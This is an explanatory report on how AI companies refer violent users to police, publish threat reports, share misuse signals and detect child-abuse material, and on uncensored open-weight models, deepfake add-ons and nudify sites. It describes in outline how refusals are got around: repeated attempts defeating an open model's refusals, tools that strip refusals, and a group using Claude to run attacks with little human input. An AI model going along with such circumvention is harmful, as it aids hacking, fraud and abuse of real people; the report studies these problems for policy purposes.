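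OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are to include anonymised examples of violence-related harm and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, and that OpenAI will choose which findings are meaningful enough to share. The reports could therefore leave out most of the information listed above.

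In the same post, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even when nothing suggests violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. This stops the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation but also stops the user from revealing more, so its effect on safety will depend partly on whether a reviewer reads the earlier messages.

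### Anthropic's referral in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes what followed, based largely on the arrest report. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers judged them serious, and the company told the police. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. By 30 September, she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told his office that she used AI like a "diary".

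The charge is unusual. Florida Statute 836.10 covers written or electronic threats of a mass shooting, so prosecutors don't have to prove that she intended to carry one out. But the statute applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A threat in a paper diary locked in a drawer presumably wouldn't qualify, whereas typing the same words to Claude sends them to a company whose staff may read them, whether or not the user realises it. Anthropic's monitoring revealed the alleged crime, and it may also be part of what makes the message a crime, though a defence lawyer could reasonably contest that.

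The case would have been fairly easy to decide under any threshold, since the messages named a target and mentioned a weapon. It reveals little about how Anthropic treats vaguer threats, and the company's published wording doesn't settle that either.

| Where the wording applies | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning |
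| OpenAI's referrals, as described in April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user doesn't state target, means and timing |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026 | Disclosure that Anthropic believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property |
| Anthropic's answers to emergency requests from governments | Danger of death or serious physical injury |

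Anthropic's privacy policy is by far the broadest of these, since it covers property and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. However, it describes what Anthropic may do with users' data, while OpenAI's rule describes when OpenAI will act. A company with such a broad policy could still report only the most extreme cases. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology blog, wrote in June that unnamed privacy advocates were worried about an earlier revision of the policy, which they thought removed a formal legal threshold for disclosure to the police.

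The narrower wording in the last row applies when the police approach Anthropic first. Anthropic normally requires a warrant, subpoena or other valid legal process before it hands over data, but makes an exception if sharing the data quickly may prevent imminent physical harm or death. If the police want data about a business customer's account, Anthropic generally tells them to ask the customer first.

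The companies' statistics on emergency requests from governments don't include users whom the companies reported on their own initiative, though the two kinds of disclosure are easy to confuse. Anthropic counted no emergency requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI counted ten in the same period and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 28. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware as noting that Anthropic's count of zero doesn't cover referrals like the one in Florida.

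Anthropic does not publish how many threats of violence it refers to the police. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 and the 15,079 reports it made to NCMEC. The closest figure is for 193 of those reports, in a category that covers imminent risk to a child but also grooming, enticement and trafficking. Press coverage cannot replace a count. Tom's Hardware described the Florida conversation as at least the third to reach police since August, but OpenAI alone made over 200 referrals between July and September.

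Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Character.AI can also set their own thresholds, because US law doesn't supply one.

### Whether the law should require a report

The case for a legal duty to report starts with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Someone at OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's account, and the company now says it should have gone to the police. A law might have forced it to report the account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. It is much less certain that the police would have prevented the attack. Trained reviewers had found no imminent plan in the shooter's messages. After a report, the police might have visited, asked about guns and arranged a mental health assessment, or they might have closed the file within a week.

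A duty to report could also make the threshold the same for every company. At present, the same words might lead to an arrest if typed into one chatbot and to nothing if typed into another. The McGill audit found that four companies' chatbots differed enormously in what they refused, so their staff probably disagree on when to call the police. Companies also have reasons to hesitate, since a referral can upset customers who value privacy and draw attention to what the chatbot said in reply. A legal standard would give those concerns less weight.

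Many American states already impose a similar duty on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, and he later killed her. The ruling is a precedent for a duty to act, but the case also shows that reporting a threat to the police may not prevent the violence.

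A therapist has also met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript. Applying a therapist's duty to hundreds of millions of users would produce many more mistakes, because most flags for rare dangers are false. The CSAM law gives some idea of what happens when companies are penalized only for failing to report. Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million false alarms in a year, with little consequence for itself. Police can manage two referrals a day spread over many countries. If fines led companies to report every doubtful case, the total could rise to thousands a day, and officers would have less time for each one.

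Mistaken reports about violence can also do more damage than mistaken reports about training data, because police officers may arrive at someone's door expecting a gunman. The Florida arrest was peaceful. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody without a conviction. Detaining him was justified to keep his son safe if he was planning to kill the boy, but if his lawyer is right, he was innocent and was held because of one side of a conversation.

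Reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. Some people have violent thoughts that they hate and would never act on, and a chatbot may be the first place they mention them. The Lee County sheriff said publicly after the arrest that "you are never truly anonymous". That may deter some people from making threats, but it could equally persuade a frightened person to say nothing to anyone. The known cases can't show how often this happens, because a person who decides not to type something leaves no record. Voluntary referrals carry the same risk, but a duty that pushed companies to report more borderline conversations would increase it.

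How well a duty would work depends mostly on how broad it is, and the known cases pull in different directions.

| Case | Target, as far as is public | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | None described; reviewers found no imminent planning | Banned the account and did not tell the police |
| Farmer in Brazil | His son and police officers | Told the FBI |
| Man in Florida | His ex-girlfriend and her family | Told the FBI |
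| Woman in Florida | A sheriff's office | Told the police |
| Stalker in the California lawsuit | Several named people | Warned none of them, according to the plaintiff |

A law that required a report only when a user seriously threatens an identifiable person or place would cover the last four cases, but the companies reported three of those without any law. Such a law might have helped the woman in California. It would probably not have covered the first Tumbler Ridge account, the case that makes people want a law. OpenAI says that account meets its current criteria, which it loosened to allow for users who leave out the details.

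A reporting duty broad enough to include the Tumbler Ridge case would have to cover people who merely seem dangerous. Companies would then have to predict violence from conversations, and they would be fined for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one. A narrower duty is easier to justify. It would set a minimum for companies that currently report nobody, and reviewers could apply it with some consistency.

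Even a narrow duty, backed by heavy penalties for failing to act, would give a small provider a reason not to look for warning signs if it applied, like the CSAM law, only to what the provider knows. OpenAI faced questions over Tumbler Ridge because its software had found the account and its staff had read it. A company that never checked its users' conversations would have had nothing to report and much less to explain. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by also requiring companies to monitor conversations, but then strangers would read the conversations of many more innocent people.

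A less demanding law could let each company set its own threshold for reporting users to the police, but require it to publish how many users it reports, to which countries, on what grounds and with what result. This would not directly protect potential victims, but it would show whether one company reports ten times as many people as another of similar size. The results would be the hardest to collect because the police hold most of that information. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months and illustrated their value with two links to news coverage.

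## Public threat reports and sharing between companies

A police referral usually concerns one dangerous person, but propaganda networks, scam rings and hacking groups work through many accounts on many services. A company that spots part of such an operation can help others find the rest. AI companies share what they know mainly by publishing threat reports, which describe malicious users they found and banned, and by exchanging information privately through industry groups.

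### From one account to a published case

An investigation can start with a classifier's flag, an outside tip or an odd post on a social network. One suspicious request seldom proves much. If a user asks for ten comments about German energy policy, a reviewer can't tell whether the user is a propagandist or a student. Investigators therefore look for other accounts with similar behaviour or shared technical traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025 edition) describes a focus on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges.

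If the text has appeared online, investigators can find the profiles that posted it and the websites those profiles promote. The finished report typically explains who seems to be behind the operation, what they used AI for, what they did without it and how many people they reached. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ten such cases, including a job scam that probably came from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines.

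A report is most useful to other companies if it contains technical indicators, such as web addresses, account names or file fingerprints, because they can search for them in their own records. Companies may also send indicators privately to those affected, before or instead of publishing them.

### A Russian campaign behind a fake institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led OpenAI to ban a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of this in the posts, most of which were in English.

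Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and gave an address in Israel. It claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and rated countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited one of them, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Another article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call the alliance the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours, so the text had probably been machine-translated.

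OpenAI found the website's articles through posts ChatGPT had written, but ChatGPT did not write the articles themselves. A second user had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and kept asking for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian.

The campaign seems to have reached few people. Most posts got few views, and the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though it is unclear how many were real. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category Three covers operations on several platforms with some sign of a genuine audience.

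OpenAI doesn't name an agency or company as the organiser. It also couldn't determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few apparently real people in Israel who had represented the institute at conferences. Its ban closed the ChatGPT accounts but didn't affect the website or the Telegram channels, which other companies host. OpenAI doesn't say whether it warned those companies or the academics whose names the site had misused.

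### Anthropic's study of 832 hacking accounts

Anthropic published a different kind of report in June 2026, one that counts what many attackers did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

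Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that 560 of the accounts (67%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", which means moving deeper into a network after breaking in. Most of these attackers therefore used AI to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it during one.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so someone who builds working malware but has no known victim can get a total of zero because one factor is zero. Adding the factors still gives that person a high score, which suits a company that wants to catch people before they attack. However, the score measures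 how worrying an account looks, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, and it may be right, but the evidence is weak. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. If Anthropic's investigators documented serious cases more fully in the second half, the share would have risen without any change in the attackers. For the same reason, the sample can't show that more people are using AI for hacking.

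Within the sample, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a long list of techniques is no longer a good sign of expertise. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack with little human input. Its score was high partly because the formula gives higher scores when the model contributes more, but a monitoring system that only counted techniques would still have underrated the group.

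Other defenders can use these findings to decide what to look for, but not to identify a particular attacker, because Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts. They say Anthropic gives technical indicators to partners in government and industry, but do not name the partners.

### Which companies publish

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, lists several a year up to June 2025. OpenAI has continued to publish them since. Its security news page, *Security*, lists a report of 30 September 2026 on a campaign to copy OpenAI's models by training another model on their answers.

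The other companies' publications are harder to compare because some cover AI models and others cover social networks or hacking in general.

| Company | Reports on malicious users | Main harms | Technical indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several a year since February 2024 | Influence campaigns, scams, hacking, model copying | Names of a website and Telegram channels in the August 2026 report |
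| Anthropic | Reports in March 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, among others | Hacking and espionage, among others | Technique codes in the June 2026 study; other indicators go to partners |
| Google | At least two on misuse of Gemini in 2025 | State-linked hacking, influence campaigns | Names of malware families in the November 2025 report |
| Microsoft | Joint research with OpenAI in February 2024; yearly reports on cyber threats in general | State-linked hacking | Names of hacking groups |
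| Meta | Several a year until at least early 2025, mainly on its social networks | Influence campaigns | Lists of web addresses |
| xAI | No series confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | No series confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | No series confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | No series confirmed | Unknown | Unknown |

xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba may have published something less prominent, and even if they haven't, they may have found a lot of misuse. xAI certainly finds some, since it filed more than 135,000 CSAM reports in 2025. The other three could investigate users of the services they host. A company that publishes nothing may have looked and found nothing, kept its findings private, or never looked. Readers could tell which if it published what it searched for and how, even when it found nothing.

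Companies have a reason not to publish misuse cases, because each one can lead to a headline about criminals using their product. Those that do publish choose which cases to include, and in most of them the company caught someone. OpenAI's long list of cases is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT attracts more propagandists than Grok or Qwen, and readers can learn little from it about the operations OpenAI missed.

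### Operations that use several models

Even a diligent company sees only what passes through its own service. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cited a Chinese influence operator to show that such activity "is not always limited to one AI model". It said malicious users may use different models at different stages of their work. The full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also describes a romance scam that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers used both manual ChatGPT prompts and an automated AI chatbot.

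Suppose a propaganda group uses one company's model to translate articles, another's to draw portraits of people who don't exist, and a third's to write software that schedules posts. Many honest customers ask for the same things, so none of the three companies has much reason to investigate. The group's activity looks suspicious only when someone combines the three companies' records.

Operators sometimes reveal details of their work in their requests to a model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write social media content for invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. They also asked it to polish their internal work reports, which revealed some of the group's security precautions. OpenAI lacks this source of information when a group writes its reports without ChatGPT.

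### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American labs can share some of this information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it has six members, the founders plus Amazon and Meta. All its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

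The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
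- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The Burke Institute campaign doesn't fit this list well, because its operators mostly asked for ordinary social media posts. A romance scam doesn't fit well either. Members can still contact each other about such cases, but the Forum's agreement doesn't seem designed for them.

The agreement has to be narrow partly because of competition law. If rivals exchanged prices, customer lists or release plans, regulators could suspect them of dividing up the market. Sharing a jailbreak reveals none of that, but sharing the name of a banned business customer is riskier, because if all six companies then refused to serve that customer, it could look like a boycott. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements comply with competition law, and recipients may use what they learn only for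 safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. It gives no count of items shared or attacks stopped, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the sharing made.

The labs have a stronger commercial motive to cooperate when they are the victims than when someone uses their chatbots to scam other people. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked theft of their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank.

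Small providers cannot yet take part in the Forum's information sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but will start with other companies that develop frontier models. The separate Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance launched in July 2026 with more than 30 companies, but without OpenAI, Google, or Anthropic (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). In August, the alliance announced plans for its own Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Unless the two groups exchange information, each may have only part of the evidence about an attacker who uses both closed and open models.

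### Lantern

Companies share more about child sexual exploitation than about most other misuse. They do so mainly through Lantern, a programme for technology and financial companies run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety. When a member finds an offender on its service, it can send the others a "signal", such as an account name, a web address or a description of the behaviour. In the photo example, the app's developer could share the account details of the man who tried to undress a fifteen-year-old. A chat platform in the programme could then check whether he had an account there and was contacting children.

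The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts 31 participating companies, of which 23 met its standard for active engagement. They shared nearly a million signals in 2025, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. That is about 77,000 actions, or roughly eight per hundred signals. The other signals weren't necessarily wrong, since the offender may have no account with the company that receives a signal, and several signals may concern one account.

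Signals also appear to have led to action less often in 2025 than in earlier years. Since it began, Lantern has carried more than two million signals and contributed to more than 350,000 actions, so 2025 accounts for nearly half of the signals but less than a quarter of the actions. This may be because companies received more duplicate signals, or acted without recording Lantern's role.

Sharing signals creates a privacy problem, because one company's mistake can put an innocent person under suspicion at many others. Lantern reduces this risk by having each recipient assess the signal and investigate its own service before acting. The person may still never learn why several companies started looking at his accounts.

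Qualifying technology companies of any kind can apply to the programme. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) says the programme had expanded to address threats including AI-generated abuse. OpenAI had joined by November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The Tech Coalition has also offered small or new companies a low-cost membership with access to its other resources.

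### Shared detection tools

A company can't share information about abuse it hasn't detected. Known images are easier to detect. In 2025, 37 members of the Tech Coalition used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching technology, which the coalition can sublicense to companies. For small firms, OpenAI recommends Image Intercept, a hash-matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, because it takes little technical skill to set up.

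Classifiers for new images have often been too expensive for small companies. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced one that approved organisations can use for free through its API. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. The classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated, which could help companies add the label that most of their reports to NCMEC have lacked.

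OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100 abusive ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would check 480 fewer innocent pictures.

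Results from early users vary. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and invideo AI counted bans rather than confirmed CSAM.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document on how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier and says it lists weaker results for the youngest children and some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. ROOST, which makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it is not a neutral source.

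To get access, an organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free program Coop does both, and a company can run it on its own servers. One person running an image app could therefore set up detection, review and reporting without paying for software.

| Channel or tool | Can a small provider use it? |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not yet |
| Lantern | Yes, if it qualifies |
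| Image Intercept | Yes, if it is an eligible small business or startup |
| OpenAI's image classifier | Yes, after approval |
| Coop | Yes, if it can run the software itself |

Even when the software is free, the developer needs someone to look at the flagged pictures, which is distressing, and decide which ones to report. The developer also has to send users' pictures to OpenAI for checking, which some customers may not accept. An image classifier can't detect an adult grooming a child in a chat. OpenAI offers open-weight text classifiers for that, and it helped companies test them at a 2026 hackathon, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026).

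These tools work only if the provider chooses to install them, and the developer of an app made for undressing people has little reason to do so.

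## Open models and small image tools

Detection tools don't help when someone runs a model on their own computer, because no company is there to install them. The owner of a small app, however, receives every photograph a user uploads and can act on what it shows. People often treat open models and small apps as a single problem because many of the apps run on open-weight models.

### Safeguards before release

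Suppose the man with the photograph of a fifteen-year-old runs an image model at home. He needs no account, no company logs his request, and nobody can ban him or take the model back. Developers also can no longer improve an open model's safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. A lab that learns of a new jailbreak can block it on its hosted model within days. It can also publish a stricter version of an open model, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

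The built-in refusals of open models are often weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

A developer therefore has its best chance to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights. It can filter the training data, since a model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then taught to refuse. Hash matching can remove known abuse images, but eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* warns that a model trained on innocent pictures of children and legal adult pornography may still be able to generate abuse material. A cautious developer would have to exclude one of the two, most likely the pornography. Users could still add the missing material through further training, though that takes more effort than typing a request.

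Developers can also test the model. The useful test is of a version without safeguards, because some users will remove them. Testing whether a model can produce CSAM is legally awkward, since a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image. The British government is giving designated bodies the power to run such tests, including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the charity behind Image Intercept.

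Another option is staged release, where the developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would release the weights at the end of that month. Two weeks is long enough for some tests but leaves very little time to learn how people misuse a model. The delay also helps only if the developer is willing to keep the weights private after a bad result.

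### Altered models on public sites

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the sites that distribute models have the most control. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, and Civitai specialises in image generators. These sites can delete a model, leave it out of search results, require an age check to download it, or ban the person who uploaded it.

These powers work less well once copies spread. The security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for text models that people had deliberately altered to remove their refusals, and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 results. The firm's *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. Producers made about 89 new altered models a month until November 2025, when a program that automates the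 work became popular, and about 338 a month after that.

Deleting one altered model therefore leaves, on average, more than two copies under other people's accounts, and some on other sites. But three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a site could remove many of them by acting against a few users. One of those three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. Such removals may not have a lasting effect, because other people can repackage the same models.

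In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier count that used a broader definition, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 180 million in total. The most downloaded, with 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered model published by Mistral itself. A few popular models also pull the average up, and one user or program can download the same file many times. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people use altered models, and a worse one of how many misuse them.

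10a Labs also looked at what people build with these models. It found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used GPT-5 to classify them. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, while document-processing tools and cybersecurity tools each made up 16%. These shares are rough because nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand.

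Removing refusals doesn't make a model answer everything. 10a Labs cites Sokhansanj's study of 8,608 uncensored models, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### Models that imitate real people

An image model can't normally draw a private individual whose photographs weren't in its training data. Users get around this by training a small add-on file on photographs of that person, which lets the model reproduce their face. Training can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

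*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". The models were downloaded nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Makers applied the tag loosely, since at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

The researchers also labelled 15,349 models by hand, all based on the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of these, 2,083 imitated identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude". Some makers surely wanted harmless portraits, while others may have avoided explicit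 labels because these would attract the site's moderators.

At the time, Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so a user could upload one with innocent sample pictures. In the hand-labelled set, about 18% of the Civitai models and 4% of the Hugging Face models were of real people. The different rules may explain part of that gap, but the set included only add-on files from Civitai and several types of model from Hugging Face, so the two samples aren't equivalent.

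Civitai enforced its rules on children much more actively. It reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM and was removing between five and ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, which suggests that sites can control what they distribute when they look for it.

Hugging Face tightened its terms in late 2025 after pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety had warned that Australians were downloading models from the site to make sexual material about children, including real children and survivors of abuse. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to reduce that risk, and Hugging Face must act when it learns that someone hasn't.

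### What offenders use to make CSAM

The IWF's analysts read the forums where offenders discuss their methods. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for making AI-generated CSAM, because they run offline and nobody moderates the requests. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some imitating known victims of abuse.

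Some of these forums advise members against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine and ban those who try to use them. Members fear that a company will keep their data and that someone could trace them. This is good evidence that monitoring worries experienced offenders. It also means companies' reports to NCMEC will tend to miss these offenders.

However, the forums are poor evidence of how less careful people behave. In a Spanish case from 2023 that the IWF describes, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and 11 boys had helped to make or circulate the pictures, which took only an app and a photograph to make.

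Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI-generated CSAM that comes from open models. The IWF can't see models on offenders' own computers or files they exchange through encrypted networks. Its count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, as open-source video models became much more widely available. But the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the total also depends on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports.

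### The nudify business

A nudify app makes sexual images of a real person from an ordinary photograph. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online harms, found 181 websites that offered this. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their audience at more than 40 million unique visitors a month, with over 9 million for the largest site. The total probably counts a person once for each site they visit.

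Traffic estimates also depend on what counts as a nudify site. ISD included face-swap and general photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors had innocent purposes. The ten most popular sites in its count had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, reported just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten leading nudify sites that it tracks.

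Most of these sites give away a few images and then charge for more, sometimes as little as $1 per image. Of the 163 sites accessible from the UK, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked them to click a button saying so, and 100 did neither.

The sites' revenue is harder to establish. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to people who brought in customers, at up to 40% of the revenue. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million (2.6 ÷ 0.4). *Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the US watchdog Tech Transparency Project, reports that phone apps capable of undressing people in images have had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, or about 25 cents a download. These figures cover everything people did with the apps, so they overstate the market for undressing people.

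Nudify businesses depend heavily on larger companies. In July 2025, Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and found that most relied on well-known companies. ISD found much the same in a larger sample.

| Service | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting or delivery | Amazon, Cloudflare | One or both served 62 of 85 sites (Indicator) |
| Hosting or delivery | Cloudflare, Vercel | Served 104 and 28 of 181 sites (ISD) |
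| Sign-in | Google | Available on 53 of 85 sites (Indicator) |
| Payment | Square, Stripe, PayPal | Named on 39, 25 and 20 of 181 sites; ISD did not confirm that they processed payments (ISD) |
| Advertising | Meta | More than 25,000 ads found in 2025 (Indicator) |
| Links from social media | YouTube, X | 1.8 million and 1.3 million visits to the top ten sites in three months (ISD) |

Some of the payment logos are misleading. When ISD studied 28 sites closely, it found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the seller and cut it off. ISD says there is no evidence that the mainstream payment and hosting companies know how these sites use their services. A company could plausibly be unaware of any particular site, since Cloudflare alone has millions of customers. It is less plausible that the companies were unaware of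 the problem in general, because journalists had been naming them publicly for at least a year.

ISD thinks a few large providers could disrupt much of the business, though the sites can move to new hosts quickly. Many of the sites belong to the same owners, who keep several web addresses partly in case they lose one. Those owners are often hard to find. One of the busiest sites, for example, has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law.

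Apple and Google ban nudify apps from their stores. Yet Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a January press release, counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent. Its Tech Transparency Project later found that both stores ran ads for such apps and suggested further search terms for finding them. ISD could still find nudify apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer showed them. The stores could have done this earlier, since their rules already banned the apps.

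### Small tools that could monitor

A man who uses a nudify site to alter a girl's photograph is much easier to trace than one who does it on his own computer. Google may know which account he used to sign in, and a payment company may know his name, but only the site also receives the photograph, and its owner earns money from the request.

A business like that has little reason to block sexual images of real people, because doing so would end its product. One British company ran three of the world's most popular nudify services, with about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. eSafety found that it marketed features for undressing "any girl" and for generating images of schoolgirls. After an official warning in September 2025, the company blocked Australian users, but this did not make its services safer for people in other countries.

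Other small firms have no such motive but also lack staff. eSafety questioned the companies behind four AI companion apps about the third quarter of 2025, and their answers are unusually detailed for firms of this size.

| App | Safety staff | Reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC or other authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Reported known material in users' prompts, but not new material |
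| Chai | 6.5 | Did not say that it reported any |
| Nomi | None dedicated; 7 staff in total | Did not say that it reported any |
| Chub AI | None dedicated | Said it reported images found in prompts |

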